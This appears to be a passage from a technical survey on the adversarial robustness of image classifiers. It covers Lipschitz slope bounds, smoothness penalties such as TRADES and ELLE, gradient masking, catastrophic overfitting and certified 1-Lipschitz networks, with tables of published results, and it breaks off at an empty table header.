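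The bound can be extremely tight in small balls. For a random five-layer network, the product of the layers' norms was 67.0, while the true slope at the centre of the ball was 0.235. The most precise version of the method gave bounds of 12.2 at ℓ2 radius 5, 1.6 at radius 1/5 and 0.235 at radius 1/625.

Xu and Sivaranjani then compared two MNIST networks with the same architecture. They trained one normally and the other with Jacobian regularisation, which penalises the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the pixels. They used a faster version of the method to bound the slope around 20 random points, and ran a 40-step PGD attack on the test set at the same radii. Three of their eight radii show the pattern. The slope bounds are averages over the 20 points.

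| ℓ2 radius | Slope bound, ordinary | Slope bound, regularised | Attack failure rate, ordinary | Attack failure rate, regularised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 78.7 | 60.0 | 9.65% | 4.25% |
| 1/16 | 71.7 | 55.5 | 2.48% | 1.97% |
| 1/256 | 17.5 | 7.4 | 1.95% | 1.87% |

"Failure" here means that the network failed, not the attack. The regularised network had the lower slope bound and the lower failure rate at every radius, and Xu and Sivaranjani conclude that their estimates closely align with robustness. But with only two networks, chance alone would rank them correctly half the time, and the comparisons at eight radii aren't independent tests.

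The differences in slope bound and failure rate don't match in size either. At radius 1/256, the ordinary network's slope bound is 2.4 times the regularised network's, yet the failure rates differ by only 0.08 percentage points. Both rates are probably just the networks' ordinary errors, since training stopped once a network reached 98% accuracy. At radius 1/2, where the failure rates differ most, the slope bounds differ by less than a third. Each network's bound is also the same at all 20 points to at least four decimal places, so the method no longer measures anything local at that radius.

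The margin formula also converted the regularised network's slope bounds into certified radii. A smaller ball gives a tighter slope bound, but the certified radius cannot exceed the ball's radius. For one image, a ball of radius 1/2 gave a certified radius of 0.011, and a ball of radius 1/64 gave 0.016, the most it allows. A ball of radius 1/256 could give no more than 0.004. On average, the best choice of ball certified a radius about six times as large as the product of the layers' norms did.

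Most of these certified radii were still between about 0.006 and 0.02, whereas PGD at radius 0.25 left the network correct on 97.3% of test images. The certificates therefore cover less than a tenth of the distance over which the network seems robust. Some of that gap may come from PGD missing adversarial examples, but most of it probably comes from the slope bound.

Jacobian regularisation is designed to lower the slope, so the regularised network's lower slope bound was expected. The network's failure rate at radius 1/2 also fell by more than half while its clean accuracy stayed at about 98%, which is a more informative result.

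## Training penalties on local slope and curvature

Several training methods, including Jacobian regularisation, add a penalty to the loss to make the network smoother around the training images. The penalty depends on the slope or curvature at only one or a few points in the ball around each image, so a low penalty proves nothing about the other points. These methods provide no certificate, so attacks are the main way to test them. However, a penalty can make a weak attack fail without making the network robust.

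### What each penalty measures

Let ℓ(x) be the loss at image x, computed with the correct label, and ∇ℓ(x) its gradient, the list of its derivatives with respect to the pixel values. Ordinary training minimises ℓ(x), and PGD adversarial training minimises ℓ(x′) at an attacked image x′. A gradient penalty adds the squared length of the gradient, with a weight β:

ℓ(x) + β·‖∇ℓ(x)‖²

If the loss is close to linear, the worst step in an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε moves every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. The loss then rises by about ε times the sum of the absolute derivatives, ‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) penalises this sum directly. The penalty measures the slope only at the training image, so the loss can still become steep a short distance away. The gradient of the loss can also be tiny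 where the network is very confident, even if its scores change steeply with the input.

Usama and Chang (2018), in *Towards Robust Neural Networks with Lipschitz Continuity*, penalise the slope of the output between an image and one copy x̄ with Gaussian noise added:

ℓ(x) + β·max(0, ‖F(x̄) − F(x)‖ / ‖x̄ − x‖ − L)

The penalty disappears once the slope in that random direction is below L, and it does not constrain any other direction. The proof that this protects the label assumes a continuous network that outputs only the labels themselves, and only a constant function meets that assumption. The experiments on CIFAR-10 used Gaussian noise and no attacks. The best setting raised accuracy under strong noise from 38.3% to 63.0% and lowered clean accuracy by about four points. The baseline had trained only on clean images, so some of the gain may come from training on noisy images.

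Curvature penalties limit how fast the gradient changes. CURE, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proposed in 2019, compares the gradient at the image with the gradient one attack step away. Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting*, write the penalty as

‖∇ℓ(x + δ) − ∇ℓ(x)‖, with δ = ε·sign(∇ℓ(x)).

This δ is the perturbation used by the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that takes a single full-size step. The penalty limits how much the gradient changes between two points but doesn't limit its size, so a loss that rises steeply in a straight line isn't penalized, because it has no curvature.

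Local linearity regularisation (LLR), from Qin and colleagues in the same year, searches the whole ball for the point where the loss departs most from its straight-line prediction:

γ = max over δ in the ball of |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x)|

Training then minimises ℓ(x) + λγ + μ·|δ*·∇ℓ(x)|, where δ* is the perturbation that gives the maximum in the definition of γ. That definition implies that the loss anywhere in the ball is at most ℓ(x) + ε·‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁ + γ. If this sum is below ln 2 ≈ 0.69, the correct class has a probability above one half throughout the ball, so the predicted label cannot change. This would certify robustness at x if γ were exact, but in practice a short gradient search gives only a lower bound on γ. The last term of the training loss also penalises the slope only in the direction of δ*.

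TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2019, compares predictions instead of gradients:

ℓ(x) + β·max over x′ in the ball of D(F(x), F(x′))

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of class probabilities, which is zero when they are identical. Only the first term uses the correct label. The second term pushes the network to keep changes in its output bounded, but doesn't restrict the slope over very short distances. An attack estimates the maximum, as in adversarial training, so the term doesn't constrain points the attack misses. A network can also lower the second term by giving all classes similar probabilities on every input, and a large β increases the incentive to do this.

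### The 2020 comparison of slope and attacked accuracy

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, tested several of these methods side by side. They first argued that a smooth, accurate and robust classifier exists if images of different classes are always at least 2r apart. The classifier gives each class the score dist(x, class)/r, where dist(x, class) is the distance from image x to the nearest member of that class, and predicts the class with the lowest score. At a genuine image, the correct class scores 0 and every other class scores at least 2. Moving the image by less than r changes each score by less than 1, so the correct class still has the lowest score.

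The closest pair of CIFAR-10 training images with different labels is 0.212 apart in the ℓ∞ norm. Half that distance, r = 0.106, is more than three times the usual attack radius of 0.031. Yang and colleagues conclude that accuracy and robustness need not conflict on such data. But the construction uses the location of every possible image of each class, which a training method has to infer from a sample. They also trained a network on the CIFAR-10 test images and reached 99.99% accuracy under attack on those same images. This shows that a standard architecture can represent such a classifier, but not that training can find it from other data.

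They then trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (nine broad classes). The networks ranged from small convolutional ones for MNIST to a 40-layer residual network for CIFAR-10. They estimated the slope much as Kim and colleagues later did, but used test images, took ten gradient steps per image, and measured output change as the sum of the absolute changes in the scores. They measured accuracy under attack using ten-step PGD.

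The table gives the CIFAR-10 results. The last column is the attacked test accuracy plus the reported gap between training and test images. The version of robust self-training used here minimises the clean loss plus λ times the attacked loss.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Slope | Attacked, test | Attacked, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 425.7 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gradient penalty | 80.7% | 28.5 | 21.3% | 25.3% |
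| LLR | 91.4% | 94.7 | 22.1% | 26.6% |
| Robust self-training, λ = 0.5 | 85.1% | 20.7 | 39.6% | 75.8% |
| Robust self-training, λ = 1 | 84.6% | 23.2 | 40.9% | 82.2% |
| Robust self-training, λ = 2 | 83.9% | 23.8 | 41.8% | 85.3% |
| PGD adversarial training | 83.5% | 26.2 | 43.5% | 93.5% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 85.0% | 28.0 | 43.7% | 88.3% |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 85.6% | 22.4 | 46.6% | 94.3% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.5% | 13.1 | 48.6% | 91.2% |

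Networks with lower slope generally had higher attacked accuracy. The smoother network did better in 33 of the 45 pairs, or 73%, close to the 70% that Kim and colleagues later found across 1,344 networks. But this pattern comes almost entirely from comparisons with the top three rows. Among the seven networks trained on attacked images, the smoother one did better in only 10 of 21 pairs, about what chance would produce.

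The gradient penalty and TRADES with β = 1 gave almost the same slope, but TRADES had twice the attacked accuracy. On Restricted ImageNet, TRADES with β = 1 had a higher slope than the gradient penalty (2,145 against 887) and still had higher attacked accuracy (79.9% against 62.1%). The margin, which the slope leaves out, probably explains this. Too much smoothing can also lower attacked accuracy. On the smaller MNIST network, TRADES with β = 6 had the lowest slope, but its attacked accuracy was 93.7%, compared with 97.2% for PGD training at three times the slope.

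Generalisation matters more here than the remaining differences in slope. The PGD-trained network correctly classified 93.5% of training images under attack, but only 43.5% of test images. This 50-point gap is ten times the difference between that network and the best TRADES network. Yang and colleagues tried to narrow such gaps with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training. On SVHN, dropout raised the attacked accuracy of TRADES with β = 3 from 54.4% to 62.4% and halved its slope. On CIFAR-10, dropout helped TRADES but not PGD training, where the slope rose and attacked accuracy stayed at about 43%.

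Part of the gap probably comes from the training recipe. Their CIFAR-10 networks trained for 120 epochs (passes through the data) without weight decay, a standard way to keep weights small. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) trained a smaller network with PGD for 30 epochs and measured 50.5% accuracy under a stronger attack at almost the same radius. Long adversarial training often lowers accuracy on attacked test images while still raising it on attacked training images, a problem called robust overfitting.

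Yang and colleagues repeated their tests with a stronger attack that targets each wrong label in turn. Accuracy under attack fell only slightly for PGD training, from 43.5% to 42.1%, but fell from 22.1% to 14.6% for LLR. About a third of LLR's apparent robustness was therefore due to the weakness of the first attack.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a network has adversarial examples but its gradients don't help find them. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes measuring how much a network masks its gradients rather than classifying it as masked or unmasked.

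A loss with a single input number t shows how masking misleads. Let the image be at t = 0, the radius be 0.1 and the loss be

ℓ(t) = 0.1 + 40·max(0, |t| − 0.06).

The loss is flat up to a distance of 0.06, then climbs steeply to 1.7 at the edge of the ball. With two classes, the label changes when the loss passes 0.69, at a distance of about 0.075, so there are adversarial examples well inside the ball. But the gradient at t = 0 is zero, so PGD started there never moves and finds none of them. A gradient search for the steepest ratio fails the same way, returning a slope of 0 when the true value within the ball is 16. A gradient penalty is also zero, so it does not lead training to change this loss.

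Starting PGD from a random point helps because 40% of the ball lies on the steep part, so ten random starts would all miss it less than 1% of the time. In an image with thousands of pixel values, the steep part can be a far smaller share of the ball. If the flat part tilts even slightly away from the steep part, an attack that uses only the sign of the gradient takes full-size steps in the wrong direction.

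ImageNet measurements by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues appear to include a real case of a flat loss without robustness. Ten-step PGD failed to fool an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 on 0.25% of 10,000 images. On those 25 or so images, the loss gradient norm ‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁ averaged 0.03, compared with about 3,000 on the rest. For an adversarially trained ResNet-50, it averaged about 12 on the images where PGD failed. By this measure, the ordinary network's loss was hundreds of times flatter than the adversarially trained network's where PGD failed, but AutoAttack fooled the ordinary network on all 25 or so of its images.

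Some defences masked gradients by design, for example by inserting a step such as JPEG compression that has no useful derivative. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) notes that many proposed defences turned out to depend on masking.

### The dispute over CLEVER

Masking also affects robustness scores that involve no attack, such as CLEVER, which Weng and colleagues introduced in 2018. CLEVER computes gradients at many random points in the ball and uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to estimate the steepest slope anywhere in the ball. It then divides the margin by that slope, as the margin certificate does, to estimate how large a perturbation the network can withstand.

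Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that CLEVER estimates, but does not guarantee, a size below which no perturbation fools the network. Gradient masking can push the estimate above the true value, so CLEVER has the same weakness as the attacks it was meant to improve on.

A follow-up paper, *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018), replied that CLEVER uses the network's raw outputs, so saturated probabilities cannot hide the slope. It added that when many points are sampled, some will probably fall outside a small region where the slope is masked. It acknowledged that layers without a derivative still needed separate treatment.

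The reply works for the one-dimensional example, where 40% of random points would reveal the slope of 40, but not in general. If the steep region fills a millionth of the ball, 100,000 random points will all miss it about nine times in ten, and no statistical extrapolation can recover a slope that is absent from the sample. A layer that rounds pixel values is worse, because its derivative is zero everywhere except at the jumps. CLEVER can be a reasonable estimate for an ordinary network, but Goodfellow was right that it isn't a guarantee.

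### Catastrophic overfitting

Masking can also arise by accident. Ten-step PGD needs ten gradient computations for every training image, so researchers tried adversarial training with FGSM, which takes a single step. That step finds the worst point exactly if the loss is linear throughout the ball, but it can miss that point once the loss stops being linear.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255. It worked for about 23 epochs, during which the loss under PGD was never more than 5% above the loss under FGSM. Then, within a single epoch, accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to zero while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. This failure is called catastrophic overfitting. They also measured gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the loss gradients at an image and at a random point in the ball around it. Gradient alignment is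 1 for a linear loss, and it fell from 0.95 to 0.05 in the same epoch.

Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, tested a collapsed network, which had learned to resist the one attack it was trained on, with FGSM steps of different sizes. A step of 2/255 often fooled it, while one of 6/255 mostly failed. The loss was low at the image, rose partway along the training step, and was low again near the end. PGD reaches the high-loss region because it takes smaller steps.

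Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse even in a network with only one layer and four filters. One filter had turned into an edge detector that amplifies noise, and setting it to zero raised the gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

As an early remedy, Wong and colleagues started the FGSM step from a random point. This raised the largest radius at which training worked on CIFAR-10 from 6/255 to 9/255, but the collapse returned at 10/255. Wong and colleagues thought the random start helped by making the training attacks more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion argued instead that it only shortened the average perturbation, which made the linear approximation more accurate. With early stopping, plain FGSM with its step cut to 7/255 reached 45.4% accuracy under PGD, close to the 45.6% with a random start and well above the 36.4% with a full step.

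Teymourian and colleagues have again argued for variety. Their method, SORA, shortens the step when the gradient changes along it, then draws a random step size for each pixel value. But their component test on PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, supports the older explanation. Removing the random draws lowered accuracy under PGD only from 45.6% to 45.4%, while removing the adaptive step size lowered it to 17.2%.

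### GradAlign and ELLE

Instead of changing the attack, one can train the network to keep the loss linear so that a single step stays accurate. GradAlign, Andriushchenko and Flammarion's own remedy, minimises

ℓ(x + δ) + λ·[1 − cos(∇ℓ(x), ∇ℓ(x + η))],

where δ is the FGSM step and η a random point in the ball. The cosine ignores the length of the gradients, so the penalty does nothing to reduce the slope. That job falls to the FGSM term. With this penalty, training on CIFAR-10 didn't collapse even at radius 32/255, but it took about three times as long as plain FGSM training. Gradient penalties are slow in general because training has to differentiate a quantity that is itself a derivative, a procedure called double backpropagation.

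ELLE, from Abad Rocamora and colleagues, avoids this by using only loss values. It draws two random points a and b in the ball and a random point c = (1 − α)a + αb on the line between them, and penalises

[ℓ(c) − (1 − α)·ℓ(a) − α·ℓ(b)]².

This penalty is zero if the loss is linear. For a smooth loss, the quantity inside the brackets is approximately −α(1 − α)/2 times the second derivative along the line from a to b, so ELLE penalises curvature without computing second derivatives. In the earlier one-dimensional example, take a = −0.1, b = 0.1 and c = 0. The loss at c is 0.1 and the average at the ends is 1.7, so the penalty is 2.56, whereas the gradient penalty was zero. A variant, ELLE-A, applies the penalty only when the linear approximation error is unusually large compared with its past values, and then gradually reduces it.

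Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared the penalties on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack. FGSM training without a penalty scored 0% at radius 8/255.

| Training | AutoAttack, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 | Clean accuracy, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLR | 42.2% | 16.9% | 42.8% |
| CURE | 43.6% | 18.3% | 52.5% |
| GradAlign | 44.7% | 17.5% | 44.4% |
| ELLE | 42.8% | 18.3% | 59.7% |
| ELLE-A | 44.3% | 18.0% | 59.2% |
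| Ten-step PGD | 47.0% | 24.8% | 59.6% |

All of the penalties prevented the total collapse, and ELLE took less than half as long as the earlier ones. At the smaller radius, GradAlign and ELLE-A came within three points of PGD training. At the larger radius, every penalty was at least six points behind, so preventing the collapse did not make the loss linear enough for one step to replace ten.

*Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (2021) found in a simple network that high local linearity of the loss may be sufficient to avoid the collapse but isn't necessary. De Palma and colleagues instead prevented the collapse with penalties based on interval bounds.

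Remedies tuned on CIFAR-10 may fail elsewhere. FGSM with strong added noise (N-FGSM) does well on the standard benchmarks, but when Teymourian and colleagues ran it on PathMNIST, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 1.9%, against 35.5% for SORA. They searched over its settings and found none that worked well there. ELLE stayed robust on these images but took more computation. They also found that gradient alignment gives a short warning. In one CIFAR-10 run, it began to fall about 50 training batches before the PGD and FGSM accuracies visibly separated. Their version of the measure compares two gradients that FGSM training already computes, so it adds almost no computation.

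### Gradient penalties on ImageNet

After results like those of Yang and colleagues, most researchers regarded the plain gradient penalty as much weaker than adversarial training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues showed in 2024 that this depends heavily on the network. They trained a Swin Transformer, a modern vision architecture, on the full ImageNet with the loss

0.8·ℓ(x) + 1.2·(ε/σ)·‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁,

where ε = 4/255 and σ = 0.225 corrects for the scaling of the pixel values. The network never trained on an attacked image. They compared it with adversarial training that used three PGD steps.

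| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% |
| Adversarial training | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% |

At the largest radius, training with the penalty achieved 92% of adversarial training's accuracy under attack, and it used about 63% of the computing time per batch. Gradient masking is unlikely to explain this result, because AutoAttack includes an attack that uses no gradients.

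Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute the difference from earlier work to the activation function. When they trained a ResNet-50 with ReLU using the gradient penalty, accuracy was only 6.8% under AutoAttack and fell to 16.9% on clean images. Replacing ReLU with GELU, a similar function with a rounded corner, raised accuracy under attack to 30.0%. The choice hardly affected adversarial training, which scored 31.6% with ReLU and 32.6% with GELU. A ReLU network is made of flat pieces, and its gradient jumps from one piece to the next, so gradient descent on the penalty provides little reliable information about how changing the weights will affect the slope. The comparison is controlled and fairly convincing, although it doesn't prove that ReLU was the only problem in the older experiments.

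They also tried a penalty that ignores the gradient's size and only pushes its pattern to match the edges in the image. This penalty alone gave 35.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 and 76.8% clean accuracy. Training can therefore improve robustness through the gradient's pattern as well as its size.

The choice of radius may have helped the gradient penalty. The penalty's shortfall against adversarial training grew from 0.4 points at 1/255 to 4.5 points at 4/255, as one would expect of a method that doesn't constrain curvature. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that plain FGSM training on ImageNet doesn't collapse at 2/255 or 4/255, which suggests that the loss stays close to linear over those distances even without explicit regularization.

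## Networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound

Slope penalties leave the slope unknown wherever training did not check it. Another approach is to build the network from layers with known Lipschitz constants. The whole network then has a known Lipschitz constant L, so the margin formula gives a certified radius for any image after one pass through the network.

### Why the layers' constants multiply

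Each layer stretches the distance between two inputs by at most its own constant, so the product of these constants is an upper bound on the whole network's constant. But this bound can be much too large. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has constant 2, so the product is 4, but together they return the input unchanged, so their true constant is 1. Orthogonal matrices, which satisfy WᵀW = I (the identity matrix), avoid this problem because they preserve the length of every vector. For a stack of them, the product and the true constant are both exactly 1. Most designs therefore aim for weights that are orthogonal or close to it, which makes the network "1-Lipschitz".

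The ReLU activation function turns negative numbers into zero, which loses some of the difference between two inputs. Many 1-Lipschitz networks instead use MaxMin, which sorts neuron values in pairs and keeps both values.

### Three ways to control the constant

The oldest method, used in Parseval networks, adds the penalty (β/2)·‖WᵀW − I‖² to the loss for each weight matrix W. This penalty is zero exactly when W is orthogonal. A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches its main directions, and the largest is its Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues show that, with the right step size, one gradient step on the penalty replaces each singular value s by s(3 − s²)/2. A value of 0.8 becomes 0.944 and then 0.995, so a few steps would be almost enough if nothing else changed the weights. But the classification loss moves the singular values away from 1 again at every update,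 and repeating the correction until it converges takes too much computation. The weights therefore end up only nearly orthogonal, and the small errors multiply across layers. If each of 27 layers has a Lipschitz constant of 1.05, the product is about 3.7.

The second method uses a formula that can only produce 1-Lipschitz layers. Training adjusts a free matrix θ, and the formula converts θ into the weights that the layer uses. The Cayley transform, which Trockman and Kolter applied to convolutional networks in 2021, computes

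A = θ − θᵀ, then W = (I − A)⁻¹(I + A).

For example, let θ have rows (3, 0.7) and (0.2, −5). Then A has rows (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0), and W has rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). Since 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, W is a rotation, and any other θ would also give an orthogonal matrix. AOL (almost-orthogonal layers) uses a simpler formula, which divides each column of θ by a number that depends on how much the columns overlap. This keeps the Lipschitz constant at or below 1 without making W exactly orthogonal. The drawback of this approach is that training has to evaluate and differentiate the formula at every step. For convolutions, the Cayley transform also requires a Fourier transform in each layer.

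*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) moves the constraint into the optimiser. The weight matrices start out orthogonal, and each update multiplies them by a small rotation, so they remain orthogonal. The exact rotation is the matrix exponential exp(A), where A comes from the gradient and satisfies Aᵀ = −A. Computing it is slow, but the steps are small, so I + A + A²/2 is usually close enough.

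The approximation introduces a small error. In two dimensions, if A has rows (0, a) and (−a, 0), the approximate rotation also stretches every vector by a factor of √(1 + a⁴/4). For a = 0.03, the stretch is about one part in ten million, but 100,000 such steps would add up to 1%. Hu and colleagues therefore replace each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the data.

Their method works on square matrices, not convolution kernels. They also proved that a convolution on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if it just shifts the image and perhaps flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore has no convolutions. It shifts a quarter of its channels by one pixel in various directions and lets the orthogonal matrices mix the channels. Without the shifts, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%. With this design they trained networks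 of up to two billion parameters on ImageNet. Transformers lag behind because standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at comparable radii.

### Margin losses and GloRo's extra class

A small Lipschitz constant doesn't help if the margins are also small. The usual ℓ2 radius on CIFAR-10 is 36/255, or about 0.141, and certifying it with L = 1 requires a margin above √2 × 0.141, or about 0.2. An ordinary network can increase its margins by scaling up all its scores, but a 1-Lipschitz network can't, so its loss determines which images get the limited margin available.

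Ordinary cross-entropy still puts substantial weight on images that are well past the threshold. With two classes, its gradient with respect to the margin has size 0.45 at a margin of 0.2 and 0.27 at a margin of 1, where the certified radius is already five times the target. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) uses a version that subtracts an offset of 0.25 from the correct class's score and then divides all scores by a "temperature" of 0.25. With the loss suitably rescaled, the gradient is 0.55 at a margin of 0.2 and only 0.05 at a margin of 1, so training concentrates on images near the threshold.

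They also showed that certified accuracy depends heavily on the loss. They trained one 1-Lipschitz architecture with a loss that divides the scores by their standard deviation plus a constant t. With t = 0, the scale of the scores cancels out, so the loss does not reward large margins. The network reached 93.2% clean accuracy and 0.0% certified accuracy at radius 36/255. With t = 0.1, the same architecture reached 76.8% clean accuracy and 61.7% certified accuracy. Both networks satisfy the same Lipschitz condition everywhere, so the condition alone does not predict certified accuracy.

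GloRo ("globally robust") networks, which Leino and colleagues introduced in 2021, build the certificate into the classification task. They add an extra class, written ⊥, that means "not certified". If y is the top class, the score of ⊥ is

F⊥ = (highest score of any other class) + √2·L·ε.

The score of ⊥ is the highest score that another class could appear to reach, relative to the top class, anywhere in the ball. The network outputs ⊥ exactly when it cannot certify its answer. In the earlier example, the top two scores were 2.1 and 1.4 and L was 1. At ε = 0.3, ⊥ scores 1.82, which is below 2.1, so the prediction is certified. At ε = 0.5, ⊥ scores 2.11, so the network outputs ⊥.

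Training uses ordinary cross-entropy over all classes, including ⊥. No training image has ⊥ as its label, so lowering ⊥'s score relative to the correct class's reduces the loss. The network can do this by raising the correct class's score, lowering the rivals' scores or reducing L. LipNeXt uses a refinement called EMMA, which sets the required margin for each image according to which class comes second.

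### Certified accuracy beside attacked accuracy

On an easy dataset, the certificates of such a network can be very tight. Tobler and colleagues trained a GloRo network with eight hidden layers on MNIST and attacked it at ℓ2 radius 0.3 with FGSM, PGD and a momentum-based variant of these. The predicted label stayed the same under every attack for 97.46% of the 10,000 test images, and their certifier proved robustness for 95.74%. Both figures count images whether or not the network classified them correctly. The attacks changed the label of 254 of the 426 images without a certificate, leaving only 172 whose robustness is unknown.

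By contrast, Xu and Sivaranjani certified their MNIST network over less than a tenth of the distance over which it seemed robust. This is probably because a GloRo network is trained against the same product of its layers' Lipschitz constants that its certifier uses, whereas their regularised network was not.

An ℓ2 radius of 0.3 is small for MNIST, and the gap could be much wider on harder data. Papers on newer networks often report only clean and certified accuracy. Hu and colleagues collected such results for CIFAR-10, including BRONet's. Lai and colleagues published BRONet, which uses orthogonal convolutions, in 2025. The last three columns give certified accuracy at three ℓ2 radii.

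| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 21M | No | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| AOL | 136M | No | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet | 68M | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64M | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256M | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| Cayley | 68M | Yes | 86.7% | 77.7% | 66.9% | 54.3% |
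| BRONet | 68M | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 256M | Yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt | 512M | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

These figures still limit the gap between attacked and certified accuracy, because attacked accuracy never exceeds clean accuracy. For the largest LipNeXt, the gap is at most 11.0 points at radius 36/255, 24.1 points at 72/255 and 36.9 points at 108/255. The real gaps are probably much smaller, since attacks will make the network misclassify some images it otherwise classifies correctly, but at the largest radius the certificate leaves a wide range of possible attacked accuracies.

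Among the networks trained without generated images, AOL has the highest certified accuracy at 108/255 (49.0%) and the lowest clean accuracy (71.6%). The 256-million-parameter LipNeXt has a certified accuracy of 43.3% at the same radius and a clean accuracy of 85.0%. Each network's true robust accuracy lies somewhere between its certified and clean accuracy, so these figures do not show which of the two would withstand attacks better.

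Networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound are easier to compare with adversarially trained ones in the ℓ∞ norm. In 2024, Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues trained SortNet, which is 1-Lipschitz in that norm, to a certified accuracy of 41.78% at radius 8/255 (*On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data*). Its clean accuracy was 54.75%, so its accuracy under attack could not be higher than that. Brau and colleagues cite an adversarially trained network that kept about 74% accuracy under attack in the same setting, at least 19 points more than SortNet.

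The resources were very unequal, since the adversarially trained network used 300 million generated images, while SortNet used 10 million and a single graphics card. The 74% is also only an upper bound on true robustness. In the ℓ2 norm, the same argument doesn't show which method is more robust, because LipNeXt's clean accuracy is high enough that either could be.

### Why certified accuracy is still low

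Part of the shortfall comes from the certificate, which can understate the true distance to the nearest change of label. A 1-Lipschitz network guarantees only that the margin falls by at most √2 per unit of distance. If the margin around an image falls at half that rate in the steepest direction, the certified radius is half the true distance. Brau and colleagues describe two-class networks designed so that the score changes at a rate of exactly 1 near the class boundary. For these networks, the certified radius equals the true distance.

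Another possible cause is that 1-Lipschitz networks cannot represent good enough classifiers. In theory, whether they can depends on the network's design. A plain stack of norm-limited ReLU layers cannot represent even the absolute value function without reducing its slope somewhere. Networks that sort their activations and 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks with residual connections can both approximate any single-output Lipschitz function.

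Experiments also suggest that limited expressiveness is not the main problem on CIFAR-10. Prach and Lampert trained a fully connected AOL network for 3,000 epochs without data augmentation, and it reached almost perfect certified accuracy on the training images, even at radius 1, which is seven times the usual radius. The network had plenty of capacity for the 50,000 training images, although it might not have enough for a much larger set.

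The larger problem is that margins shrink on new images. Another of their 1-Lipschitz networks certified 93% of CIFAR-10 training images at radius 36/255 but only 62% of test images. To explain why robust classifiers generalise so poorly, they constructed a problem in which each input has d − 1 coordinates equal to +1 or −1 and a last coordinate equal to +δ or −δ, where δ is tiny. An arbitrary rule assigns one of two labels to each combination of the first d − 1 coordinates, and the sign of the last coordinate always matches the label. A classifier that uses only the last coordinate is perfect on clean data, but a change of size δ can erase that coordinate. A robust classifier has to learn the rule. One that knew the whole rule would be perfectly robust, but because the rule is arbitrary, examples give no information about combinations they don't include. With 2ᵈ⁻⁷ examples, a classifier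 sees at most 1/64 of the combinations, and average robust accuracy stays below 51%.

CIFAR-10 appears to have a milder version of this structure. Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions in which the images vary most, and an ordinary network still reached 85% test accuracy on the remaining 2% or so of the variance. Patterns this faint help an ordinary classifier, but a small perturbation can erase them. The 16 directions of greatest variance hold 72% of the total, but an ordinary network trained on them alone reached only 43% test accuracy. When Prach and Lampert combined these 16 directions with the faint ones and left out those in between, ordinary test accuracy was 86%, while certified accuracy was 35%. Robust classifiers thus seem to depend on patterns of intermediate strength, which are harder to learn from a limited number of examples.

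### Extra and generated data

If generalisation is the bottleneck, more data should help. Prach and Lampert trained 1-Lipschitz networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 of different sizes, using more epochs for the smaller subsets to keep total computation the same. Each doubling of the data added about five points of certified accuracy at radius 36/255. Training longer on the same data helped much less. A fully connected network did about as well as a convolutional one, which is unusual for image classification and suggests that data matters more than architecture here.

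CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so researchers add artificial ones from diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. Altstidl and colleagues used a diffusion model trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set and made 70% of the images in each epoch artificial. The table shows results for the largest or longest-trained version of each network. LOT is another formula for orthogonal layers. Like SortNet, ℓ∞-dist Net is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm.

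| Network | Norm and radius | Certified, real images only | Certified, with generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
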